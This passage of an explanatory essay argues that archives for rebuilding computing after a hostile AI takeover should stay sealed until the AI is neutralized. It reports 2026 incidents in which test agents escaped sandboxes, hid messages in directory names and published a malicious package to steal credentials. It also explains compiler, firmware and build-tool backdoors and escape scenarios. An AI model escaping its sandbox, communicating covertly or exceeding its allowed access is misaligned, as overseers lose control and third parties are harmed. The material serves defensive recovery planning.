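# Recovery Archives as Single-Use Assets and the Case Against Opening Them Too Early

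## What a recovery archive is and what opening it means

A recovery archive is an offline store of software, hardware, keys and instructions that people keep for rebuilding trustworthy computing after a disaster. A small company might keep a safe containing an installation disk, a backup drive and a laptop that has never been connected to a network. After a fire or a disk failure, the owner opens the safe. Deciding whether to open an archive is harder when the disaster is a hostile AI that has broken into widely used systems. The attacker may still be active, and opening the archive could then spoil or expose the only clean copy. The custodians, who hold the archive and carry out the decision to open it, might be able to use it only once.

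Almost nobody has written about that decision directly. The case for waiting has to draw on plans for AI emergencies, cyberattack recoveries, decision theory and experience with physical archives, and much of it is inference.

### An attacker that may still be there

RAND, a US research organisation, has run an exercise simulating roughly this kind of crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs in which participants played senior US national security officials. The participants first faced a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading through global digital infrastructure, with no known motive. Many participants thought the attack could fatally compromise existing systems. They wanted secure communications and backup systems in place beforehand,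 and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. The attack was a premise of the exercise, so we can learn from it what decision-makers might find missing, but not how likely such an attack is.

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes responding with containment, then neutralization, then recovery. During containment, people stop the AI from acting or spreading by cutting off what it runs on, such as data centres, networks, power and robots. Neutralization then removes the AI, including any dormant copy (a stored, inactive copy that can restart later). Recovery is the rebuilding of damaged systems and institutions. The order matters because the AI may survive containment in a confined state. Gruetzemacher warns that restoring the networks while the AI survives "resets the clock" to the conditions before containment.

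Gruetzemacher does not treat the order as absolute. On this account, recovery can begin once the AI is contained, though it will be easier once the AI is gone. People could also leave some containment measures in place indefinitely, or replace the network and computing infrastructure outright, which would give nearly complete confidence that the threat had ended. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would go that far unless the damage had come close to existential. Replacement on any scale needs software and machines from somewhere the AI has not reached, and a recovery archive is meant to supply them. Custodians could open it during containment, while the AI is confined but still running, or after neutralization. The dispute over opening too early is mostly about opening during containment.

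The framework is conceptual and has not been tested on a real case. It adapts computer security's usual incident-response cycle to an adversary that nobody has yet had to remove.

### Two incidents from 2026

No AI has yet taken over widely used systems, but in 2026 AI agents under test broke into real infrastructure that their developers never meant them to reach. Two of these cases are relevant to recovery.

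OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the first. OpenAI was running agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a shared package server from which agents installed software. Agents had learned to leave one another notes on that server and to send internet requests through it, and by 4 July their activity had crashed it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the weaknesses it knew of and rebuilt the service. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July agents had found another way onto the internet and had set up a new message board by hiding messages in directory names. Between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and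 datasets, and ran code on 41 of its production server workers.

The events relevant to recovery archives took place from 5 to 8 July. The rebuild wiped the notes and closed the known holes, but agents of the same kind then resumed the same kind of task, and the repaired service held for about a day. This is a small example of restoring a system before removing the cause of the trouble. The parallel is limited because the people leading the response did not yet know about the message board, so they never weighed the risk of restarting. The agents were also hunting for answers, not attempting a takeover, and OpenAI describes the intrusions as a byproduct of their trying to pass the test.

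Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the other case. The model Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a target machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model came across instructions for a fictional company's developers to install a Python package that did not exist. It then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was a security firm's scanner, which installs packages to check them for malware. The malicious code took the firm's credentials, which the model used to get further into the firm's systems.

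Anthropic at first said that the model believed it was in a simulation. In a later and fuller assessment, Anthropic withdrew that confident claim and concluded that the model had read the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no goal beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so this too was no bid for control. The case is relevant because people rebuilding after an attack would want to download software from repositories like PyPI and check it with scanners like that one, and a single agent got through both within an hour.

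### What the archive would have to contain

There seems to be no standard inventory for such an archive, so the list below is based on what is needed to restart essential services when nobody trusts the machines already in use.

- System images, which are ready-to-install copies of operating systems and of the programs that run essential services. They offer the quickest way to a working machine.
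- Source code, the human-readable form of the same software, so that people can inspect it, repair it and build it afresh.
- A minimal set of build tools, such as the compilers that turn source code into running programs. A tampered compiler can produce tampered programs from clean source, and a small set is easier to check.
- Spare machines, including drives or scanners that can read the archive's own media.
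- Verification keys and checksums, with which custodians can confirm that a file is the one its maker signed. These need protection from alteration but can be public. Any private signing keys also need secrecy, so merely exposing them does damage.
- Printed instructions, because nobody should have to trust a screen to learn how to begin.

A society that runs on AI agents would need more. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) examines dormant compromises hidden in agent systems. It warns that investigators who compare only a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can miss the most likely hiding places, which include startup prompts, plugins, tool definitions and memory databases. It recommends rebuilding each changeable part from a known-good, independently protected source and restoring network access in steps.

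"Known-good" means believed, on stated evidence, to be free of an attacker's changes, and that evidence is hard to get. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026), which covers ransomware in manufacturing, describes a failure it calls backup over-trust, in which responders assume that the newest or handiest backup is clean without checking it. Restoring one contaminated identity system, which decides who may log in, can let the attacker back in. The need for evidence also makes it hard to choose how old a recovery archive should be. There is strong reason to believe that a copy custodians sealed before capable AI agents existed is free of AI tampering, but its software is old and full of flaws that people have since found. A copy from last month runs modern services, but with much weaker assurance that it is clean.

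The archive is kept offline so that an attacker can't reach it, and there is experimental support for this. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) reports tests in which attackers corrupted the files that an AI agent depends on, and defenders then tried to restore them. Ordinary backups worked unless the attack also destroyed the backups within the agent's reach. In that case only protected storage survived, and defenders used it to restore exact, working copies after all eight attacks tested. The outcome depended on whether the compromised agent could reach the backup. The experiment was far smaller than a worldwide compromise, but the result should carry over, since a more capable attacker can reach more places. Each successful restore also erased a legitimate update that the experimenters had planted, because going back to a clean copy discards legitimate changes along with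 the attacker's.

Recovering a single machine is a more familiar task. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes the thorough method, which is to wipe the disk, reinstall the operating system from known-good media, change every credential and check the rest of the network for signs that the attacker spread. This assumes that a clean installation disk is easy to replace and that most of the surrounding network is sound. A recovery archive is for situations in which neither assumption holds.

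Ordinary backup advice fits recovery archives badly in another way. The manufacturing study reports that the US and British cybersecurity agencies recommend backups that are offline, tested and scanned. Custodians can keep an archive offline for decades, but they cannot test or scan it without at least partly opening it.

### What existing archives offer

The GitHub Arctic Code Vault is perhaps the best-known offline archive of software. The code-hosting company GitHub copied every active public repository on 2 February 2020 and stored the result, 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film, in a disused coal mine in Svalbard. GitHub intends the archive to preserve the software for future generations over a thousand years. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* says that every reel carries a human-readable guide to recovering the data. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* (2022) mentions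 practical uses, such as a sudden need for lost software, but also acknowledges that the archive's value may turn out to be mostly historical. Because future readers may not know what software is, GitHub added a "Tech Tree" of mostly human-readable works on computers and the technologies they depend on.

The vault would help with a recovery in some ways, because it is offline and holds source code that GitHub copied before AI agents could tamper with software on any scale. But it has large gaps. GitHub left out binaries (compiled, ready-to-run files) above 100 kilobytes, except from the more popular repositories, so much of the software would have to be built before use. GitHub's *FAQ* adds that the archive includes the other software a project depends on only if that software was in the project's own repository or elsewhere on GitHub. The frozen copy lacks later security fixes, so an attacker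 could look up its weaknesses in public records. GitHub chose repositories by recent activity and by how many users had starred them, which is no evidence that the code is free of tampering. Its descriptions of the vault mention no stock of trusted machines. GitHub planned to consider a new snapshot every five years, but there is no sign of a later one.

No public archive built for recovery from a hostile AI seems to exist. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* surveys the emergency measures that AI companies and others are working on, and all of them aim to detect or stop a rogue system: monitors that alert staff, a product that blocks an agent's credentials, and a proposal for chips that need authorisation to run. These are containment measures in the terms above. A government or company could have a recovery archive and would have good reason to keep it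 secret, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence that none exists.

### Five degrees of opening

Opening an archive is better understood as a range of steps than as a single act. It includes any step that brings the contents into contact with outside equipment, networks or people, and these steps vary greatly in what they put at risk.

1. *Inspecting the container.* Custodians check seals, locks and humidity without touching what is inside. This sits at the very edge of the definition. It can reveal a break-in, though anyone watching may learn where the archive is and that its custodians are thinking about using it.
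2. *Reading the contents.* Someone puts a disk in a drive, or film under a scanner, and compares the data with printed checksums. Outside equipment now touches the clean copy, and the reading machine takes in any secrets stored there.
3. *Running the contents in isolation.* Custodians start the archived software in an isolated recovery environment, a separate set of machines cut off from compromised networks. Only at this point do they find out whether the archive works.
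4. *Connecting to a network.* Restored machines begin to exchange data with others, and a distant attacker can try to reach them directly.
5. *Distributing copies.* Hospitals, utilities and government offices receive the software and install it. Nobody can recall those copies, and an attacker who obtains one can study it at leisure.

The last two degrees of opening bring most of the public benefit and most of the exposure. Custodians who stop at the third degree and reseal the archive may have lost very little, provided they worked from a duplicate or from media the equipment could not write to. Distribution also protects the archive in one way, because once there are a thousand clean copies, its survival no longer depends on any single copy.

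An opening is premature if the attacker can still reach, alter or learn from what comes out. That depends on how far the archive is opened as well as when. On a given day, it might be safe enough to read a disk in a sealed room but reckless to connect the restored machine to anything.

### The argument for waiting

A single-use asset is something whose first use is likely to end its value for any later use. A flare is single-use by design, but a recovery archive would be single-use only because of its circumstances, and the argument for keeping it shut has to show that those circumstances hold. To state that argument, let P be the chance that a sealed archive is still usable after one period, say a month, and let S be the chance that the archive is still trustworthy one period after custodians open it.

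1. Once a hostile AI has compromised ordinary systems, people cannot rebuild trustworthy computing from those systems alone. They need a known-good source from outside.
2. The archive is the only such source, or its copies are so alike that a single event or disclosure would spoil them all (a common-cause loss).
3. While the AI is still active, opening the archive gives it a substantial chance to alter the contents or to learn enough to defeat them.
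4. Custodians could not reliably detect that loss in time, and could not make good the archive afterwards.
5. For as long as the AI remains active, the archive is therefore safer shut than open: P is greater than S. Waiting also gives people time to neutralize the AI or to learn more about it, which makes a later opening safer.
6. The harm that people suffer by going without the archive in the meantime is smaller than the value that waiting protects.
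7. A hostile AI that understood all this would have reason to provoke an early opening, so custodians should treat sudden pressure to open with some suspicion.

Custodians should therefore not open the archive, at least to the fourth or fifth degree, until they have good evidence of neutralization or premise 6 is no longer true.

Premises 2 and 4 distinguish this argument from ordinary backup advice. If either fails, the archive is much less of a single-use asset. Custodians with independent copies could open one and use what they learned to handle the next better, and custodians who could detect and undo tampering could recover from a mistake. The conclusion can stand without premise 7. Premise 6 is the only one that limits how long to wait. Custodians may never be able to confirm that the last dormant copy is gone, and in that case premises 1 to 5 alone would keep the archive shut permanently.

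## How opening an archive can spoil the clean copy

The argument for waiting assumes that an active attacker has a substantial chance of spoiling an opened archive, and that custodians could neither notice the damage in time nor repair it. To test those assumptions, suppose custodians take one disk out of a sealed container and want to use its system images, source code and compiler to set up a working network. They have to put the disk in a reader, install a system on some machine, build the programs that exist only as source code, and connect the result to other machines. Trust can fail in five ways during this process.

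1. The reading machine alters the disk or misreports its contents.
2. Tampered firmware survives a clean installation.
3. A compromised compiler turns clean source code into tampered programs.
4. The attacker breaks into old, unpatched software once it is on a network.
5. The attacker learns about the archive and prepares against the copies that remain.

The attacks on firmware, compilers and unpatched software are documented in real cases or working demonstrations. The claims about the machine that reads the archive, and about what the attacker might learn, are mostly inferred from related examples.

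### Reading the disk

A remote attacker cannot reach an archive disk in its container, but once the disk is in a drive, any software that controls the drive can damage it. In the experiments in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, backups failed only when the compromised agent could reach them and the attack was designed to destroy them. An archive disk meets the first condition only when custodians load it into a machine that the attacker controls.

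Marking the disk read-only may not help much. The same experimenters tried several ways of stopping an agent from changing one of its memory files. Ordinary read-only permissions kept the agent from overwriting the file directly, but the agent could still delete or replace it. Three stricter operating-system controls blocked all six kinds of change the experimenters attempted. These results assume that the operating system is sound. An attacker who controls the reading machine's operating system can ignore any such setting, so the protection has to come from a medium or drive that physically cannot write.

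A tampered machine can misreport what is on a disk, even if nobody can alter the disk itself. Custodians would normally have the machine compute the disk's checksum, then compare the result with a printed one. But a tampered machine could compute the true checksum and then pass on altered files. It could also display a wrong checksum for a sound disk, and custodians might throw the disk away. Security software on the same machine offers little reassurance. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, warns that defences running on a machine do not detect malware beneath its operating system.

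There seems to be no published test of an attack through archive-reading equipment. A close precedent is a back door that Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, once hid in a compiler. Schneier writes in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* that the victim never noticed the attack. The victim examined the compiled programs with a disassembler, which translates them into a form people can read, but found nothing because the compiler had rigged the disassembler too. However, the programmer who writes as thaliaarchi says in *Trusting Trust* that someone noticed the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and rebuilt it in a way that happened to remove the back door. If thaliaarchi is right, the file size gave away the code that the rigged disassembler had hidden. Custodians who read the disk on two machines of different make and age would have a similar chance of catching a discrepancy.

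Satellite operators have a similar problem, because they cannot inspect a satellite and depend on the reports it sends. In *Trust Without Boundaries* (2026), Vanlyssel, Roman and colleagues put a malicious component into NASA's core Flight System, running in NASA's spacecraft simulator. The component sent a device the same command that the device's proper controller would send. Logs, telemetry and ground-station data did not reliably show which of the two had sent it. The malicious component could also suppress event reports or issue them under another component's name. Custodians with a single reading machine would likewise have to rely on a suspect system's reports about itself.

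### Installing the system

If the disk reads correctly, custodians can install a clean operating system from it. This replaces what is on the machine's hard drive but not the firmware, which is software stored in chips on the motherboard that starts the machine before the operating system loads. Most computers use a standard type of firmware called UEFI. *Peacock* (2026) explains that an attacker who has compromised the firmware can keep control even after someone reinstalls the operating system or replaces the storage.

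Spring and Radesky of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, describe several depths of UEFI malware infection in *A Call to Action*. Some malware survives only a restart. Other malware survives a reinstallation, which matters because most incident responders treat a freshly installed machine as clean. The deepest kind survives the replacement of some physical parts, and a machine infected that badly "basically needs to be thrown away rather than repaired". In *LoJax*, the security company ESET reports firmware malware from the hacking group Sednit that could survive both a Windows reinstallation and a new hard drive. ESET confirmed at least one successful installation and believed the malware was the first of its kind found in real use.

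Going back to a saved state can also fail because the reset does not cover everything. In the satellite experiments, the malicious component stored data, triggered a processor reset and then resumed its altered behaviour without further instruction. Vanlyssel and colleagues also examined KubOS, a flight system that can restore an earlier version of its operating system. User data survives the restoration, so an attacker's files might too.

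Custodians can avoid most of this by installing the archived system only on the archive's own spare machines, which have been out of reach since they were sealed away. That works for a few machines in a closed room but not for distribution, because hospitals and utilities would install the software on machines they already have, some of which may have tampered firmware. A clean disk could therefore pass every test in the isolated recovery environment, and systems installed from it in the field could still be compromised.

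There are partial defences. *A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections* (2026) notes that correctly configured UEFI firmware runs only signed programs that match an approved list. It also describes SPDM, an industry standard meant to protect hardware and firmware, which would let a machine check the devices connected to it. Both defences depend on a trustworthy record of what to accept, which custodians would need to have put in the archive before sealing it.

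### Building programs from source

Some of the software on the disk may exist only as source code, which custodians need a compiler to turn into running programs. The archived compiler would be the safest one to use. They might need one from outside if the archived compiler does not run on their machines, or if the archive, like GitHub's Arctic vault, left out most large ready-to-run files.

Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), explains why this is dangerous. It builds the attack from two harmless observations. A program can print an exact copy of its own source code, along with any extra material it carries, and a compiler can retain information that its source code no longer contains. Thompson's example of the second is the symbol for a vertical tab. Programmers first write in the compiler's source code that the symbol stands for character number 11,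 then compile the compiler and install the result. They can then replace the number in the source code with the symbol itself. Every later version will still translate the symbol correctly, because it gets the number from the version that compiled it.

Thompson used this to hide a back door. The altered compiler recognised the Unix login program and compiled it so that it accepted an extra password. That change alone would have been easy to find in the compiler's source code. So the compiler also recognised its own source code, and whenever it compiled itself it put both alterations into the new version. Thompson could then restore the original source code, which would look clean to any reader but still produce a tampered compiler when compiled with the tampered one. Reading every line of the archived source code would therefore not protect custodians from a bad compiler.

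### Checking with a second compiler

David A. Wheeler developed diverse double-compiling, a way to detect this kind of tampering. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* summarises the method and the work behind it. In the simplest case, custodians have a suspect compiler A, which is supposed to have compiled itself from source code s, and an independent compiler T that can handle the same language. Here, c(s, X) means the program produced by compiling s with compiler X.

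1. Compile the source code with the independent compiler: B₁ = c(s, T).
2. Compile the same source code again, using that result as the compiler: B₂ = c(s, B₁).
3. Compare B₂ with A, bit for bit.

B₁ will usually look nothing like A, because different compilers produce different code. But if both are faithful versions of s, they should behave the same way and produce identical output when they compile s. An unaltered A therefore matches B₂, while an A with Thompson's alteration matches only if T contains a matching alteration. The method needs a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input, as most do. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a deliberately corrupted compiler. The later version of the method also covers compilers built by a different parent compiler.

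The compiler T can be slow, and even not entirely trustworthy, as long as it contains nothing that would affect this particular test. Wheeler also points out that the defender can choose T after the attack, so an attacker would have to have subverted every compiler the defender might pick. Custodians who want that advantage need several unrelated compilers to choose from.

A match shows only that the program corresponds to its source code. If the source code is malicious, a match doesn't make the program safe, although people can at least find the problem by reading the source. Compilers are also only one of the tools used to build software.

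### Tampering with a whole Linux distribution

Malka, Sharma and colleagues exploited that gap in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026). They worked with NixOS, a Linux distribution (a complete operating system with a large collection of programs). NixOS starts from a "bootstrap seed" of roughly twenty ready-made programs. It uses them to build fresh copies of its basic tools in several stages, then builds everything else with those tools. The researchers assumed an attacker who could replace one program in the seed but not change any source code or build instructions.

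In an attack on NixOS, a tampered copy of *strip*, a small utility that removes unneeded information from finished programs, replaced the original in the seed. *Strip* doesn't process source code, but NixOS runs it by default at the end of every build, including builds of *strip* itself. The tampered copy added hidden code to the next copy, which did the same to the one after it, until the hidden code reached the final set of tools, which kept no reference to the seed.

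The final *strip* added the hidden code to the other programs it processed. When someone started one of those programs, the hidden code ran first, followed by the real program. In the experiment, the hidden code only printed a fixed message, but the researchers note that it could have stolen passwords. If it detected that it was running during a build, it printed nothing so that it wouldn't disrupt tests.

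The researchers built the complete NixOS graphical installer with the tampered seed, and every build succeeded. It contained 3,799 programs that a user could start, of which 3,791 could run from the command line. All of those printed the message except Firefox, because Firefox's build instructions skip *strip*. The researchers then ran the distribution's functional tests, which take a full virtual machine through tasks such as using graphical applications and installing the system from scratch. None failed.

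Malka and colleagues argue that diverse double-compiling would miss this attack because the method changes only the compiler. The tampered *strip* would process both sides of the comparison, so the two results would match. Reproducible builds, in which independent parties build the same source code and check that they get identical files, have the same weakness. If all the parties start from the same tampered seed, they will all get the same tampered files. A comparison should still expose the tampering if the second party uses an entirely separate set of build tools, but custodians could make that comparison only if their archive held two such sets.

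The demonstration covers only one distribution, and others may not run *strip* by default. The researchers also deliberately made the prototype easy to detect by having it print a message and label its own code. But they found a second NixOS tool that meets all the conditions for the attack, and two more that plausibly do. They also suggest that a real attacker could infect only new copies of *strip*, possibly for years, until one reached its target.

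In the third degree of opening, custodians run the archived software in isolation to find out whether it works. The tampered NixOS installer did work, so if custodians had built it in an isolated recovery environment and run the usual tests, they would have had no reason to reject it.

### Starting from a few hundred bytes

Another approach is to shrink the seed until people can check it by hand. Guix, a software project that also produces a Linux distribution, calls this a full-source bootstrap. In *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, Janneke (2023) announced that Guix could trace more than 22,000 packages back to a 357-byte program that only turns pairs of typed digits and letters into the corresponding bytes. Guix uses this program to build a series of more capable tools, ending in a basic C compiler. It uses that compiler to build a larger one and, after several more steps, an old version of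 GCC, from which it builds the rest of the system. Guix counts the seed as source code because it corresponds byte for byte to a commented text file that anyone can read.

Custodians of a recovery archive could print the seed on one sheet of paper and keep the rest as source code, so they would no longer have to trust twenty ready-made programs. They might not even need a computer to enter the seed. Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2026) show developers in April 2026 discussing what looked like a hardware version of the seed program, with buttons for writing bytes and jumping to them.

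At the time of Janneke's announcement, Guix needed not only the 357-byte seed but also a ready-made program of about 25 megabytes, some 70,000 times the seed's size, to run the early steps. The kernel, the core of the operating system on which all this runs, was also outside the bootstrap. A related project, live-bootstrap, aims to go from minimal seeds to a working operating system, but according to its documentation, nobody has yet found a way to do so without first preparing the process on another system. Janneke's chain also relies on very old programs, which paulj (2024), in the reader comment *Very cool*, considers a threat in itself because the cryptographic hashes used to check files weaken with age.

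The seed still has to run on some machine. Thompson warned that tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels, and that a well-made alteration to a processor's built-in code would be "almost impossible to detect". Wheeler thinks a version of diverse double-compiling could apply to hardware, but showing that two chips are equal is much harder than showing that two files are. In 2016, University of Michigan researchers demonstrated a way for a single employee at a chip factory to sabotage a processor. Spare machines made before capable AI existed help here because no AI tampered with their chips, though people might have.

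### Connecting the restored machine

Even if the custodians have made no mistakes so far and everything they have installed is exactly what its makers released, it may still be unsafe to connect. A valid signature shows that a file is genuine, but a genuine file can have serious flaws that people discovered after the archive was sealed.

Attackers already use genuine old files. Spring and Radesky describe BlackLotus, UEFI malware that can replace a file on a Windows machine with an earlier, vulnerable version and then exploit the vulnerability. The manufacturer's updates had fixed the flaw, but the machine still accepted the old version until someone revoked it. Custodians who restore an archived system put the old version back themselves. It would pass verification with the archive's own keys, and any list of revoked files in the archive would be as old as the rest.

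The obvious remedy is to install the missing updates, but they came out after the archive was sealed, so custodians must get them from outside. If they connect the machine in order to download updates, the attacker may get in first. Recent attacks on Cisco firewalls show why that could have lasting effects. According to CISA, attackers exploited flaws in the firewalls' software and installed malware called FIRESTARTER, which survives both patching and restarts. They could then return without using the original flaws again. National Law Review's *CISA Warning* (2026) says that the malware affects devices that attackers had compromised before September 2025, and Hackread's *Cisco Firewalls Hit by Stealthy FIRESTARTER Backdoor* reports that they were still returning to some systems in March 2026. Installing the updates afterwards did not undo the break-in. (Unplugging the device for at least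 a minute does clear this particular malware, but a responder has to know that.)

So custodians would have to bring the updates in on separate media and check them before connecting anything. That takes time and could let in a tampered update, because the updates come from the world that the attacker has compromised. How quickly an AI can find flaws in old software affects how much of this risk custodians can accept. They could also limit the risk by connecting restored machines only to one another.

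### What the attacker learns

Each degree of opening an archive can expose something, from the container's location at the first degree to complete copies of the software at the last.

Nobody seems to have studied what an attacker could do with such knowledge of a recovery archive, but some of it is easy to infer. An attacker who knows the exact software in one copy can search at leisure for flaws that every identical copy shares, so a single opening could lead to a common-cause loss even if the other copies stay in their containers. Losing private signing keys is worse, because the attacker could sign tampered files that custodians elsewhere would accept as genuine. Names and addresses would let the attacker target the people and places involved.

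An attacker could also use knowledge of the custodians' checks. Wheeler's method is strong partly because the attacker cannot predict which compiler the defender will choose. If the archive contains only two compilers and the attacker learns which, it knows which ones to subvert. In the NixOS experiment, the hidden code stayed inactive during builds because it could detect them. An attacker that knew what the isolated recovery environment looked like could write code that behaved perfectly there.

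Much of an archive may already be public, however, as everything in GitHub's vault was, and then reading it tells the attacker little beyond the fact that someone chose to preserve it. The attacker also can't use that knowledge against a sealed disk without physical access or another opening, so disclosure mostly makes the next opening more dangerous.

### Which losses custodians can reverse

These routes lead to three kinds of loss. The archive's contents may be altered, the attacker may read them, or custodians may lose confidence in them because nobody can show whether they were altered. An archive is a single-use asset only to the extent that custodians cannot reverse these losses.

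Of the five routes, only the reading machine changes the archive disk directly. Tampered firmware, a bad compiler or a network attack spoils the restored system but leaves the disk unchanged. Custodians who still have an unaltered disk can wipe or discard the machine and try again, though this uses up equipment. If an archive has six spare machines and each failed attempt ruins the firmware of one, the custodians have at most six attempts. Write-once media prevent changes to the disk, and a duplicate makes them repairable, so the damage is irreversible only when custodians let a machine write to their sole copy.

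People can lose confidence in the clean copy even if nobody has tampered with it, for example because someone used a reading machine before checking it or left a container unguarded for a night. Monitoring tools may not show whether tampering occurred. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* compared several on 55 attacks and 60 ordinary runs. A tool that looked for unfamiliar patterns of system activity flagged all 55 attacks, but also 58 of the ordinary runs. The two tools with the fewest false alarms flagged only three ordinary runs, but they could assess only 23 of the attacks. Tracing who had changed a file did not help, because the agent's own process had made both the malicious and the legitimate changes.

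A sealed disk is an easier case because it should not change at all. One tool in that study, which only checked whether files had changed, caught 52 of the 55 attacks. All of its false alarms came from legitimate updates, which an archive does not have. Custodians can make the same check on a disk with a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents that changes if the contents do. They must have kept the hash out of the attacker's reach and need a sound machine to recompute it. They can also compare the disk with an independent copy, since an attacker would have to alter both in the same way to escape detection. If the copies differ, at least one has changed, and custodians need a hash or a third copy to tell which.

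A hash can confirm only that the archive still matches what custodians sealed. If the software had already been tampered with by then, the hash will still match. A hash also can't verify a restored system that has been running for a while, because the system will have changed for legitimate reasons as well. Custodians who want to return such a system to an earlier state must decide which state to trust. The agent experiments avoided this problem because the experimenters already knew which snapshot was good.

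Disclosure cannot be undone, because no one can make the attacker forget what they have read. Write-once media don't prevent an attacker from reading the archive, and an extra copy with the same contents doesn't make them secret again. Custodians can sometimes deal with the consequences by moving a container, appointing new custodians or fixing a flaw that the attacker has found. They can also replace a signing key, but only if they have a trusted way to tell everyone who relies on the old one, and a compromised society may not have one. Public source code, verification keys and checksums need no such repair, because the archive never depended on keeping them secret. An archive is therefore closer to being single-use the more it depends on secrets.

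## Cyberattack recoveries: restoring too soon and depending on one clean copy

Companies often have to restore computers after a cyberattack before they are sure that the attacker has gone. Few of them depend on a recovery archive in the full sense, because they can usually get fresh software from outside. But they face the custodians' choice on a smaller scale, since they must decide when to connect a clean copy to machines that the attacker may still control. If restoring too early tends to waste clean copies, we should see it in these incidents.

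Recovery in these cases depends heavily on domain controllers, the servers that control who may log in to what on a Windows network. They hold a directory of users and machines, usually Microsoft's Active Directory. An attacker who takes over a domain controller can log in almost anywhere on the network. A company that has lost all its domain controllers may have good backups of every other server and still be unable to run them as a network, because nothing can check who is logging in.

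### The airport check-in attack of September 2025

Collins Aerospace, a US supplier owned by the aerospace and defence company RTX, makes MUSE, a system that lets several airlines share the same check-in desks and boarding gates. On the evening of Friday 19 September 2025, MUSE began to fail at European airports including Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin, and airline staff went back to checking passengers in by hand. RTX's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to US investors, attributes the incident to ransomware, malicious software that typically encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them.

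By Monday 22 September, Collins said it had almost finished the necessary software updates. Brussels Airport still asked airlines to cancel nearly 140 of that day's departures because Collins could not yet supply a secure new version, according to Biometric Update's *EU airport disruptions caused by ransomware attack on Collins Aerospace MUSE*. Capital Business' *EU cyber agency says airport software held to ransom by criminals* (2025), which carries the BBC's story, reports from an internal memo to Heathrow staff that Collins had rebuilt and relaunched its systems and then discovered that the hackers still had access. The attack might have corrupted more than a thousand computers, and technicians had to repair most of them in person. Collins also told airline staff logged in to MUSE not to log out or switch off their computers, which would make sense if the login servers were unreliable.

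Two days later, BBC's *Man arrested in connection with cyber-attack on airports* reported that Collins appeared to be rebuilding again after trying to relaunch on Monday. Airlines were to plan for at least another week of manual work. The BBC was already reporting a failed relaunch on Monday, so it is unclear whether Collins tried to relaunch once or twice.

In a social media post included in BornCity's *Follow-up on security incident at Collins Aerospace that interrupts airports* (2025), the security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that ARINC, the Collins business behind MUSE, had restored domain controllers from backup, after which the attacker "got back in and started trashing more stuff". Beaumont thought the company should pause and get the attacker out before rebuilding anything. If that account is right, ARINC opened its backup too early.

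The next attempt went more slowly. Muncaster (2025), in *AI Autopsy*, found that 11 days after the attack no airport appeared to have restored any of its MUSE terminals. Flughafen Berlin Brandenburg's *Update on cyber attack on BER service provider* (2025) set out a plan in which Collins would restore the central system by Sunday 5 October, the airport's IT department would test its security, and only then would the airlines reconnect, a few at a time. The central system came back that Sunday, 16 days after the attack, and GNA's *Berlin airport systems fixed after cyberattack two weeks ago* (2025) reports that the first tests went well.

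The company has confirmed only part of this story. RTX's filing acknowledges ransomware on systems that support MUSE, says those systems ran on customers' networks outside RTX's own, and expects no material effect on its finances. Collins Aerospace's *MUSE System Update* (2025), dated 24 September, refers to a "cyber intrusion" and promises wider deployment as security testing is completed. Neither document mentions a failed relaunch, and Collins declined to comment on the memo. The evidence that the attacker came back is therefore a leaked memo and a researcher's posts, which may not be independent of each other. Teiss' *Over 1.5 Million Sensitive Records Targeted in Collins Aerospace Data Breach* reports that a criminal group called Everest blames the shutdown on Collins itself, not ransomware. Everest also says it holds the passengers' data, so it has its own reasons to make that claim,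 and the EU's cybersecurity agency agrees with RTX that there was ransomware.

### How an attacker can defeat a clean backup

Neither Collins nor Beaumont has explained publicly how the attacker got back in. BornCity infers that Collins had not found the original point of entry. The backup might also have contained something the attacker planted, or the attacker might still have had access to another machine.

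Stolen passwords could also defeat even a perfect backup. Restoring a domain controller brings back the old accounts and passwords, so an attacker who copied the directory earlier can log in as a member of staff. The DFIR Report, which publishes analyses of real intrusions, describes one in which attackers reached a domain controller and a backup server on the second and third days and used Windows' own backup tool to extract the directory. They had also created accounts with the highest privileges. A backup made after that would include the attackers' accounts, and an earlier one would still include passwords they had stolen. After restoring either one, the victim would have to change the credentials before letting anyone connect.

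The same thing could happen to a recovery archive. If it contains passwords or private keys that people still use elsewhere, an attacker can steal them from the live systems without accessing the archive.

Collins does not seem to have used up its clean software. It lost time, and by Beaumont's account the attacker destroyed more systems, but the company was able to rebuild. Because Collins makes MUSE, it could presumably go back to its own source code. The incident supports the claim that opening a clean copy within an active attacker's reach is dangerous, but not the stronger claim that the loss is beyond repair.

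### Keeping the network closed

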